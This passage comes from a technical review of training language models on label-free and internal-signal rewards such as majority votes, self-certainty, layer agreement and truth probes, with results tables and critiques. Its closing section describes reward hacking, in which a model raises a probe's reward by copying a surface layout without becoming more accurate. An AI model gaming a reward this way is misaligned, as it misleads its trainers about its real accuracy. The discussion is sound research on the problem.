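| Self-certainty (how far the next-token probabilities are from equal) | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short, because every extra token lowers the product |
| Low uncertainty about the next token (two versions) | Responses became repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict |

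An agreement reward could fail in the last of these ways, since layers also tend to settle early on predictable text.

He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using one of the rewards for low uncertainty. On 22 problems, training made the model more certain of its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was correct. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring of the eight samples was usually correct, because GRPO relies on how samples for the same question rank against each other.

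Training that strengthened errors on one problem sometimes improved the model's answers to another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two other problems then went from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was already known to be more confident in the right answers to them.

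Over 600 steps, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When the 32 problems were chosen because the majority vote was wrong on nearly all of them, the model still improved on two competition tests. The reward almost never favored correct answers on those problems, so that can't explain the improvement. The model may instead have learned something useful for any problem, such as a more reliable answer format.

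He and colleagues therefore recommend such rewards for adapting a model to a small, specific set of questions. This approach is less useful for factual accuracy, where the aim is to reduce falsehoods on every subject a user might ask about.

How long a model can train before it fails depends heavily on the initial model. With majority voting as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. For a 1.5B Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, over 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end of the run.

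The researchers turn this difference into a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give. Across seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195 under deliberately harsh settings. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on known answers, so a short run meant to collapse can help choose a model for a longer run. Doing these short runs on all seven models takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all properly.

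Checking whether a reward matches the truth requires known answers, although the paper describes the measure as label-free. The seven values also form two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between a weak group and a strong one.

### Does layer agreement sharpen too?

The rewards in these experiments come from the model's output, so the results don't automatically apply to layer agreement. The formula still applies, because it holds for any fixed reward, but the middle layers could favour a less common answer, whereas a majority vote always favours the most common one. If the layers favoured the correct answer that started at 40%, training would raise its probability to 83%.

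Rewarding layer agreement therefore strengthens whichever answer the middle layers favor, whether or not it matches the one the output favors. But the layers often favor the model's errors too, as the earlier results on settling depth and associated errors suggest.

Each update changes both the votes and the scores from the policy's own layers, so if a false answer leads early, further training can widen that lead. A frozen copy avoids this feedback loop but keeps any wrong ranking it starts with.

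### Evidence in favour

Some label-free rewards have produced large gains. The best-known example is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It uses GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. For an answer $y$ and a vocabulary $V$,

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v\in V}\log\left(|V|\;p(v\,|\,x,y_{<t})\right)$$

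This is 0 if the model considers every next token equally likely, and it grows as the probabilities become more unequal. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared several rewards:

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (harder mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
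| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 39.8% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 37.9% |

Intuitor's results were close to those of training on known answers in mathematics and much better in programming, which it had not trained on. But it made almost no difference to scores on MMLU-Pro, the test in the table that depends most on knowledge.

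Some of the gains on other models have little to do with reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it often produced repetitive gibberish with the researchers' prompt, so it probably learned more about writing a readable answer than about arithmetic.

Self-certainty is also poorly suited to short factual answers. Like a comparison of layers only with each other, it uses the model's state before the model picks a word, so it gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score at that point. Long reasoning gives the reward much more to measure.

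The early gains don't always last. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Intuitor, and each model's accuracy on the training problems rose and then fell. On separate test problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell to zero while their self-certainty rose.

### Agreement across different versions of a question

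A trainer can reword a question and reward answers that stay the same, instead of comparing answers to a single wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does this for models that answer from retrieved documents. Its method, Con-RAG, samples four answers to each of six rewordings and rewards each answer by its average word overlap with answers to the other rewordings.

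The researchers compared this with a reward for word overlap with a reference answer, using Llama-3.1-8B and long answers to questions from Natural Questions. Another language model judged which answers were factually correct:

| Reward | Judged correct | Word overlap with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61% | 26.9 |
| Overlap with the reference answer | 52% | 37.4 |
| Overlap with answers to other rewordings | 59% | 23.5 |

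Training with the label-free agreement reward gave judged accuracy 7 points higher than training with the reference answers, although the resulting answers shared much less wording with the references. This is a good reason not to treat word overlap as a measure of truth. But the untrained system did better than both, so both kinds of training reduced accuracy, and the agreement reward reduced it less.

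Results on other questions were more positive, though part of the improvement may be superficial. Con-RAG raised the judged accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B on the open-ended questions in ELI5 from 38% to 58%. But without that training, the model reached 52% when it sampled answers at a moderate temperature instead of decoding greedily, a change that adds no knowledge.

On TriviaQA, training the same model only for agreement raised exact matches from 42% to 51.5%. The share of responses that contained the correct answer anywhere rose only from 58% to 59%, so the model mostly learned to answer more briefly. The rewordings for this test also relied on labels. The language model that wrote them was given the correct answer, because rewordings written without it often changed the meaning of the question.

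When a model uses retrieval, agreement across rewordings has one advantage over votes on a single question. Different wordings retrieve different documents, so an answer that stays the same across all of them may have support from several sources. A model without retrieval lacks the information from those documents and could repeat the same misconception for every wording.

The clearest success comes from questions about images. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether one object is to the left of another. They then changed the image or the question in ways that should affect the answer predictably. For example, flipping the image from left to right should reverse the answer, while cropping it around the objects should not change the answer. They rewarded each pair of answers that was consistent with the change.

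With this reward, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 63.4% to 76.8% on average across four tasks, compared with 79.6% for training on true labels. In a version that trained on all four tasks together, rewarding agreement worked better than training on labels when the researchers randomly reversed 20% of the labels.

The extra information comes from geometry and language, which determine how two answers must relate but not which one is true. A model that always confused left with right would pass the test for flipped images every time, much as CCS can't distinguish a probe from its opposite. The method works because the models started out right more often than wrong. Many facts don't have such a test. For example, no simple change to a question about Australia's capital would expose a model that consistently answers Sydney.

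### Why random and majority rewards are necessary controls

If a model improves after training on layer agreement, something other than its hidden states may be the cause. The model could have learned a better answer format, or the reward could have made its most common answers more likely, as a majority-vote reward would. *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) separates these effects with four conditions: no training, random rewards, majority-vote rewards and rewards for true answers.

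The difference between random rewards and no training shows what the training process does by itself. The next step, from random to majority rewards, shows the effect of sharpening, and the step from majority to true rewards shows the value of knowing the answers. Gao calculated these steps in a simplified simulation of GRPO. The starting strength in the table is the probability that the model's most common answer is correct:

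| Starting strength | No training | Random reward | Majority reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.9% | 16.6% | 9.0% | 35.9% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 73.0% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |

Majority voting gave the strongest model nearly all of the benefit of true labels but cut the weakest model's accuracy almost in half. A label-free reward can therefore look excellent or harmful depending only on which model researchers test.

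The simulation doesn't include language, so random rewards can't improve formatting there, as they might in a real model. Gao's check on a real model consisted only of choosing among six answers to each of 24 problems, without any training. But Gao also cites a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which rewards given without checking correctness greatly improved Qwen-Math models, though results differed for Llama and OLMo.

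To show that hidden states contribute something, an agreement reward would have to outperform a majority-vote reward when both are used to train the same model on the same questions for the same number of steps. Intuitor did so in programming but not in mathematics, where majority voting scored about two points higher. Majority voting also needs no labels, so the comparison requires only one more training run.

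### Breaking the self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed response to the problem so far in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, published at ICML in 2026 as *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. They measure three ways a model's rewards for its own answers go wrong.

The earlier group of answers about Australia's capital contains "Sydney" twice, "Canberra" once and "Melbourne" once. A majority vote gives a reward of 1 to each "Sydney" and 0 to the others, while a correct reward would give 1 only to "Canberra". The noise rate, which is the average error in the rewards, is 0.75 because three of the four rewards are wrong.

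The self-feedback rate measures how closely the rewards follow the model's own preferred answer. It is always 1 for a majority vote. The symmetry measure is the ratio of correct answers that get too little reward (one here) to wrong answers that get too much (two), minus the ratio expected if errors were equally likely for correct and wrong answers. A negative value means that the rewards are too high for wrong answers.

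The researchers tested each effect separately by adding controlled errors to true rewards on arithmetic problems. More noise lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Stronger self-feedback amplified both good and bad updates. A strict agreement reward should therefore do less damage than a lenient one, even if it misses some true answers.

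One remedy, RLER, trains two models together and pools their answers. The reward combines a vote across both models with a softer score, which is the share of each model's answers that match the one being scored, averaged over the two models. The softer score gets more weight as the models become more confident in the leading answer, which limits the reward for a confident error. RLER also discards some copies of the leading answer when confidence in it is low, and merges the models into one at the end.

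These are the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests, with eight attempts at each problem:

| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Known answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Tan, Yuan and colleagues report a 13.6% relative improvement over majority voting, which is 4.5 percentage points. RLER comes close to training on known answers, but it still sharpens. The last column shows that after training, the model could solve fewer problems at least once in repeated attempts. On factual questions, the model would similarly lose some of the rare correct answers that a better reward could have strengthened.

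Like detectors that consult a second model, pooling helps when the two models make different mistakes, but not when they share a misconception.

### Stricter votes, added labels and early stopping

Lu and colleagues still use self-certainty but make the reward harder to earn. Their method sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and averages the certainty in several sections of that ranking. One answer beats another if it is more certain in enough of the sections. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others, so a long stretch of predictable filler is no longer enough to earn one.

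In one test, rewarding only the most certain 10% of tokens produced fast gains followed by a large decline, while rewarding only the least certain 10% preserved more of the gains. The gains from an agreement reward might also last longer if it ignored tokens on which the model's layers almost always agree.

The averages below cover 12 tests of mathematics and science. The two-level vote is measured at the end of training, while the other rewards are measured at their best point on a validation set:

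| Model | No training | Intuitor | Majority vote | Two-level vote | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The two-level vote clearly improves on Intuitor and reduces the late decline. It also beats training on known answers for both Qwen models, so, as with Latent-GRPO, the labelled runs may not have been as good as they could have been. On ScienceQA, the school science test among the 12, it changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every model. The method compares certainty more robustly, but a model can be certain of a false answer in any section of the ranking.

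Adding a reward for matching known answers can correct such errors directly. On TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5-3B's responses contained the correct answer 59% of the time with Con-RAG's agreement reward, 60.4% with an accuracy reward, and 68% with both. Agreement can therefore make labelled training more effective. If the accuracy reward is larger than any possible difference in the agreement reward, the correct answer will earn the highest total reward on every labelled question. On unlabelled questions, the reward still depends only on agreement.

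Early stopping limits the damage from long training, but the trainer needs a validation set with known answers to decide when to stop, because the reward keeps rising as accuracy falls. Stopping early also doesn't protect the questions on which the model favours a false answer. In the worked example, a much shorter run might raise average accuracy from 54% to 58%, but by then the correct answers that started at 40% would already have fallen to 29%. To detect this loss, the trainer has to measure validation accuracy on those questions separately.

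None of these remedies can supply a fact that the models involved don't have. Rewards based on checks that are easier than the task look more promising to He and colleagues. They had a model check its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, and its accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse. But checking whether Canberra is the capital of Australia takes the same knowledge as naming the capital.

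## What happened when models were trained on internal signals of factuality?

Several experiments have reduced a model's falsehoods by training it on signals of its own knowledge. But every successful experiment that used hidden states also used truth labels, which came from reference answers or from a stronger model with a search engine. The experiments that succeeded without truth labels took their signal from the model's written answers.

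### Rewarding what a model is sure of

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used a model's confidence instead of fact-checking. GPT-3.5 split each biography or medical answer into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7B then answered each question 20 times. A claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group, so 18 replies of "cello" would give 0.9. A text's score was the average of its claims' scores. The method applies self-consistency to each claim and doesn't use hidden states.

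They then compared texts written for the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from such pairs without computing rewards during training. It minimises

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred text and $y_l$ the other one. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred text, relative to the original model, rises by more than that of the other.

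For comparison, they also ranked texts by how many of their claims Wikipedia supported. These are the average numbers of facts per text for Llama-1-7B:

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled texts without ranking | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Ranking by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Ranking by Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |

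Ranking by confidence removed three quarters of the wrong facts from the biographies, but also almost a quarter of the correct ones. In the medical answers, it slightly increased the number of both wrong and correct facts. Only the Wikipedia ranking reduced errors on both tasks without losing correct facts.

The lost facts may result from the score itself, which measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether that answer matches the claim. If a biography says that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute, but the model answers "cello" 18 out of 20 times when asked about his instrument, the false claim still scores 0.9. Training therefore favours subjects on which the model answers consistently, and a model can score higher by leaving out claims on which its answers vary. Training doesn't always reduce the number of correct facts, though. With the chat version of Llama-2-7B, confidence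 ranking raised the number of correct facts in biographies from 19.0 to 20.9 and lowered the number of wrong ones from 6.4 to 4.8.

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama models, after a tuning step that improved the models' estimates of their own confidence, and used the judgements to choose preferred answers for DPO. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* reports substantial gains in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, short answers and biographies. The signal is the model's response to a prompt, so the method doesn't show whether hidden states contain more information about truth than that response does.

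In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma-3-12B for corrections that it rated highly itself, and the model began to hallucinate more. They attribute this to Gemma's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones. Judging a correction is probably harder than judging a short answer, so this doesn't contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues found. But it shows that a model has to be good at judging a task before its judgements can serve as a reward for that task.

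### The first rewards from probes

In the Cambridge master's dissertation *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) built a reward from the hidden states of UnifiedQA-v2, a 3-billion-parameter question-answering model separate from the policy being trained. The reward program inserted the policy's answer into a question about whether the text was truthful, and made one copy ending in "yes" and another ending in "no". A probe compared UnifiedQA's hidden states for the two copies.

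Macijauskas tried a label-free probe called VINC, a faster relative of contrast-consistent search, and an ordinary probe trained on labels. The software did use some labels with VINC, to determine which end of its scale meant "true". These are the AUROCs on text made from his datasets:

| Data | VINC | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets combined | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.75 | 0.97 |
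| Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI) | 0.54 | 0.94 |

Training the old GPT-2 XL model with VINC as the reward produced little or no improvement. VINC's lack of labels may not be the cause, because GPT-2 XL also failed with the labelled probe. When it was supposed to name the sentiment of a film review, it wrote things like "Let us know".

Macijauskas then switched to Vicuna, a more capable chat model, and used the labelled probe on QNLI. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 81.2% for one version of Vicuna and from 69.0% to 87.0% for another. He didn't train Vicuna with a label-free probe. When he checked the rewards these probes would have given, he found them too unreliable to use.

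Even the successful training was fragile. The labelled probe gave high scores to some replies that were neither "Yes" nor "No", so Macijauskas had to give those replies a fixed reward of −1. Every run broke down before completing one pass through the training data, and he kept versions of the model saved before that point.

The gains are also weak evidence that a model can learn from its own knowledge. QNLI supplies the sentence that may contain the answer, so it mainly tests reading comprehension. UnifiedQA had already been trained on the dataset QNLI is derived from, so Vicuna was learning from a model with more training on the task. On TruthfulQA, a closer test of factual accuracy, the two versions gained only 1.6 and 1.5 points.

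In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) probed the model they were training. Their probe reads the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model answers, and predicts whether the model can answer correctly. It was right more than 85% of the time in most tests. However, they labelled a question only if the model's five sampled answers all looked clearly right or all looked clearly wrong, which left out the difficult cases.

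To decide which responses to prefer, the researchers added the probe's score to three others. One measures how similar the model's answers are to each other, and two compare an answer with a reference answer that GPT-3.5 wrote from a Wikipedia passage. They ranked the factual answer above an expression of uncertainty when the model seemed able to answer correctly, and uncertainty above a made-up answer when it didn't. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it in PPO.

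For Qwen-chat-14B, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 56.2%. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 76.5% to 87.2%, but accuracy on MMLU barely changed (64.2% to 64.5%). The probe gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't have done much to rank them. At most, it helped decide when the model should express uncertainty. Much of the remaining training signal came from the comparison with reference answers.

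### How *Features as Rewards* works

The most thorough test of probes as a reward is the February 2026 work by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They began with about 20,000 LongFact++ prompts, which ask for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma-3-12B-IT answered each prompt four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and none for 23%. The remaining 12% were unclear, including claims on which the two checks disagreed.

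The researchers then showed Gemma each unsupported claim and asked it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Gemma maintained 39%, retracted 13% and tried to correct 48%. Gemini judged that 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing, but that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one. Gemma therefore replaced a false claim with a true one only about 7% of the time. For most of its errors, it either didn't know the right fact or couldn't produce it when asked.

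Four probes were trained on these labels. Two monitor the text by finding claims and estimating whether each is false. The other two grade Gemma's responses to flagged claims, one for corrections and one for retractions.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it. The monitoring probes use the copy's hidden states to flag claims with at least a 70% estimated chance of being false. The trainer then collects 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim, runs the attempts through the frozen copy, and grades them with the reward probes. If the probes estimate that a correction succeeds with probability $p_c$, or a retraction with probability $p_r$, the rewards are

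$$r_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p_c), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\;\text{clip}(p_r-\lambda)$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. Unreadable attempts get −0.2. Empty ones get 0, and so does maintaining the claim. The penalty $\lambda$ grows when retractions make up more than 40% of attempts, because the model might otherwise retract everything.

The factor of 0.65 has a similar effect to the reward for abstaining in *TruthRL*. If $\lambda$ is 0, a retraction with a 90% chance of success earns about 0.59. A correction earns more only if the probe gives it a better than 59% chance of being right. The reward therefore encourages the model to correct claims when it can do so reliably and retract them otherwise.

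The reward scores only how the model deals with flagged claims, not its first draft. If the model makes fewer errors in its first draft, that is a side effect of learning to correct itself.

### Where the 58% comes from

After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 new prompts and reported 58% fewer hallucinations. This figure describes the trained model working together with the monitoring probes. Their detailed results show how the number of false claims per answer falls:

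| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without help | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections placed in the text as the model writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| Counting the errors that those corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest reduction in errors comes from interrupting the model. When the monitor flags a claim, the model adds a remark such as "actually, let me check that", corrects or retracts the claim, and continues. The rest of the answer contains fewer errors. This may be because the model avoids building on the mistake, or because having just corrected itself makes it more careful.

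The 13% in the last row is a net figure. The model resolved about 3.1 errors per answer, but it also wrongly changed or withdrew about 0.9 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake.

The 10% reduction in false claims matters most for judging whether training makes a model more truthful, because it is the only improvement a user would get without the probes. About 25% of the trained model's claims were still false, compared with about 28% before training.

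The original model also made about 31% fewer errors when it ran with the monitor, with the same probes flagging its claims and its own untrained corrections inserted into the text. This is over half of the headline reduction. Prasad and colleagues attribute 24.9 points of it to the effect of the inserted text on what followed.

The 58% reduction was also measured with the trained model writing 32 attempts for each flagged claim and the reward probes helping to choose one, while the untrained model wrote only one. With one attempt each, the reductions are about 57% for the trained model and 31% for the untrained model, so training accounts for about 25 points.

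Reinforcement learning was better than imitating good examples. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on corrections and retractions from the data used for the probes, errors fell by 39% with monitoring and not at all without it. They tested that version only once, but the gap is large.

### Did the model find a shortcut?

The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. In blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time. Training changed the model's next-word probabilities about a quarter to a third more on false claims than on true ones, although the difference varied a lot between answers.

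The model may have lost a little knowledge during training. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than one point. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect a change in how the model presents its answers rather than lost knowledge.

The monitor missed 44% of the false claims (a recall of 0.56) when the model's corrections were part of the text. Of every 100 errors, the model replaced about 12 with the right fact and properly retracted about 20. It mishandled another 24 that the monitor had caught. The results don't show how many of the missed errors were confident.

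The model also became too ready to abandon true claims. Before training, it stood by 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged, depending on the test run. Afterward, it almost never did, because standing by a claim always earned a reward of 0, even if the claim was true.

In about 3% of answers, a bad correction disrupted the rest of the answer. In response to a prompt about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model began to discuss the case, then wrote that it knew of no such case, and kept alternating between the two.

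### What happens to the probes after training?

During training, the reward probes read only the frozen copy's hidden states. Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. They had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help pick the best. Responses chosen using the frozen copy's hidden states resolved 55.5% of the errors that the monitor had correctly flagged, compared with 55.3% for those chosen using the trained model's. The probes therefore ranked responses almost as well on the trained model's hidden states, so the system can run without a second copy of the model.

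Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can change its behaviour far more easily than its representations, but the experiment doesn't really test that. The reward was computed from a frozen copy of the model, so the policy couldn't increase it by changing its own representations. The result shows that 360 steps of this training didn't disturb the probes by accident. The next section covers training that does create an incentive to change the representations.

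### Hidden states or written grades?

Prasad and colleagues compared using the model's hidden states with using its written judgement to choose between responses. They had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose one using either the reward probes, which read the hidden states, or Gemma's own rating of each response from 1 to 10. The responses chosen with the probes resolved about 34% of the correctly flagged errors, compared with 22% for those chosen with Gemma's ratings and 17% for a single response with no selection. They report the probes' lead over Gemma's ratings as nearly 15 percentage points, but it is about 12 in these detailed results.

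The probes and Gemma's written grades were used to choose from the same responses, so the probes' better results came from a better signal. But the probes were trained on over 600,000 graded examples, while Gemma rated the responses from a prompt alone. The probes' advantage therefore reflects both the information in the hidden states and the training on labels. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same examples to improve its written grades would help separate these two effects.

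### Cost and grading

Running the reward probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while checking the same number of responses with Gemini would have cost about $344,000 in search fees alone. The $3,800 excludes the labels needed to build the probes. Labelling the claims and grading the attempted corrections would add roughly $60,000, assuming the same price per search and one search charge per request. The total is still much lower, and the probes can be reused, but most of the saving comes from paying for labels once instead of throughout training.

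Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts and search tools. If it consistently mistakes some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes will learn that mistake and the evaluation won't reveal it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a major failure unlikely. An independent grader would better show how much of the 58% is real.

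### A reward from attention heads

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies an internal signal to a system that answers from supplied documents. One component plans the query, another selects the evidence and a third writes the answer. All three share a frozen language model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights.

The signal comes from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Each head $h$ in layer $l$ outputs a vector $c_t^{l,h}$ for each token $t$ of the answer. The method takes the length of that vector and averages it over the $T$ tokens:

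$$\bar{x}^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert c_t^{l,h}\rVert_2$$

The researchers looked for heads whose average differed consistently between true and false answers to the same TruthfulQA questions. They then trained a small network, the critic, to turn statistics from those heads into a risk score $H$ between 0 and 1. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.76 on TruthfulQA answers that it had not trained on. They froze the critic and used PPO to train the three components with the shared reward

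$$R = F_1 - 0.08\,H$$

where $F_1$ measures word overlap with a known correct answer. The critic can change the reward by at most 0.08, while the overlap score can change it by up to 1. Most of the reward therefore still depends on reference answers, which the method needs for every training question.

The main comparison is with MMOA-RAG, an earlier system that also trains several components together but rewards only word overlap. These are the shares of answers with at least one claim that the supplied evidence didn't support, as judged by GPT-4o-mini on a dataset called RAGTruth:

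| Model | MMOA-RAG | With the attention critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% | 10.7 points |
| Llama3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% | 5.6 points |
| Llama2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% | 3.3 points |

A second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar rates for the new system on the two models where the researchers tried it (21.1% for Qwen3-8B and 24.1% for Llama2-13B).

It is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the critic. The researchers trained a version without it, but they report only how well its answers matched the reference answers, not how many contained unsupported claims. That version's average scores for Qwen3-8B were slightly lower than MMOA-RAG's, so MMOA-RAG differs from the full system in more than the critic, and its 32.0% can't be used in place of the missing figure.

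Another test kept the critic's scores but shuffled them among the answers in each training batch. The shuffled scores carry no information about which answers are risky. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth:

| Reward | Recall | Exact match | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 43.8 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| With shuffled risk scores | 38.2 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| With correct risk scores | 48.1 | 38.2 | 47.9 |

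Shuffled scores produced about two thirds of the gain in exact matches and half the gain in $F_1$, which suggests that random variation between runs or a general effect of the penalty explains part of the improvement. Recall is better evidence for the critic, because it rose with the correct scores and fell with the shuffled ones. The results of this test don't include how many answers were unsupported either.

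The critic also learned to recognise factual accuracy, while RAGTruth tests faithfulness to the supplied evidence. A separate critic, which the system did not use, reached an AUROC of 0.74 when trained on RAGTruth's labels, so attention heads carry information about evidence.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was why a Russian grand duke's wife had died, and the selected passages didn't give the cause. The system answered "not mentioned", which was faithful to those passages. The reference answer was "stroke", and the critic gave the system's answer a high risk score. A reward like this could teach a system to guess when it should admit that the evidence is missing.

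### Why success with labels doesn't carry over

The experiments differ most in where their information about truth came from:

| Work | What earned the reward | Truth labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, ranking by confidence | Agreement among 20 sampled answers | None | Far fewer errors in biographies; mixed results on medical questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's written judgement of its own answers | None in the judgements themselves | More accurate answers |
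| Macijauskas, VINC | Hidden states of another model | To set the probe's sign and scale | Little or no improvement |
| Macijauskas, labelled probe | Hidden states of another model | Once, to train the probe | 18 to 23 points more on QNLI |
| Liang and colleagues | A reward model trained on rankings from a probe, consistency and reference answers | Once, to build the rankings | 3 points more on average across benchmarks for Qwen-chat-14B |
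| Prasad and colleagues | Probes on a frozen copy | Once, to train the probes | 10% fewer false claims alone, 58% fewer with monitoring |
| *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG* | Word overlap, minus a risk score from attention heads | Once for the critic; throughout for word overlap | 3 to 11 points fewer unsupported answers |

The successes with labelled probes show that hidden states contain useful information and that reinforcement learning can use it. They don't show that a fixed formula for layer agreement would find the same information. A labelled probe learns which of the many patterns in the hidden states go with true claims, while an agreement score assumes that agreement does.

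Macijauskas compared two probes that used hidden states from the same model and the same kind of prompt. On QNLI, the probe trained with labels would rank a random true text above a random false one 94 times out of 100, while VINC would do so only 54 times. A reward based on VINC would therefore favour the false text in almost half of comparisons. VINC doesn't measure layer agreement, but in the *PARALLAX* tests, layer agreement ranked answers worse than chance, while a probe trained with labels on the same model did well.

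Tian and colleagues' confidence ranking is the best evidence here that training can reduce factual errors without truth labels. But the ranking measures agreement among written answers, so it isn't evidence that rewarding agreement between layers would work. It would be a useful control in an experiment on layer agreement, as would a majority-vote reward.

The data from Prasad and colleagues also suggest where a label-free reward would work poorly. Gemma kept 39% of its false claims even after a prompt said that a grader had flagged them. The labels marked those claims as false, so the monitoring probe could learn to classify similar claims as likely false. A layer-agreement score uses no labels, so it would have rewarded those claims if Gemma's layers agreed on them.

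## Does an internal signal stay reliable once a model is trained on it?

A signal that predicts correct answers can stop predicting them once it becomes the reward. Most such signals also respond to features that merely accompany correct answers, such as a tidy layout. Training may increase those features instead of accuracy, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose 90% of a model's correct solutions follow a step-by-step layout, compared with 10% of its wrong ones. A probe that detected only the layout would have an AUROC of 0.90. If the probe's score became the reward, the model could earn the maximum by using the layout every time, which is easier than solving more problems. Right and wrong solutions would then get the same score, and the AUROC would drop to 0.5. Testing the probe on new solutions from the original model wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the layout is still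 correlated with correctness in those solutions.

### Reading a signal and training on it

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested this question directly, though on a small scale, in their June 2026 Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They used one probe both to choose among a model's answers and to train the model.

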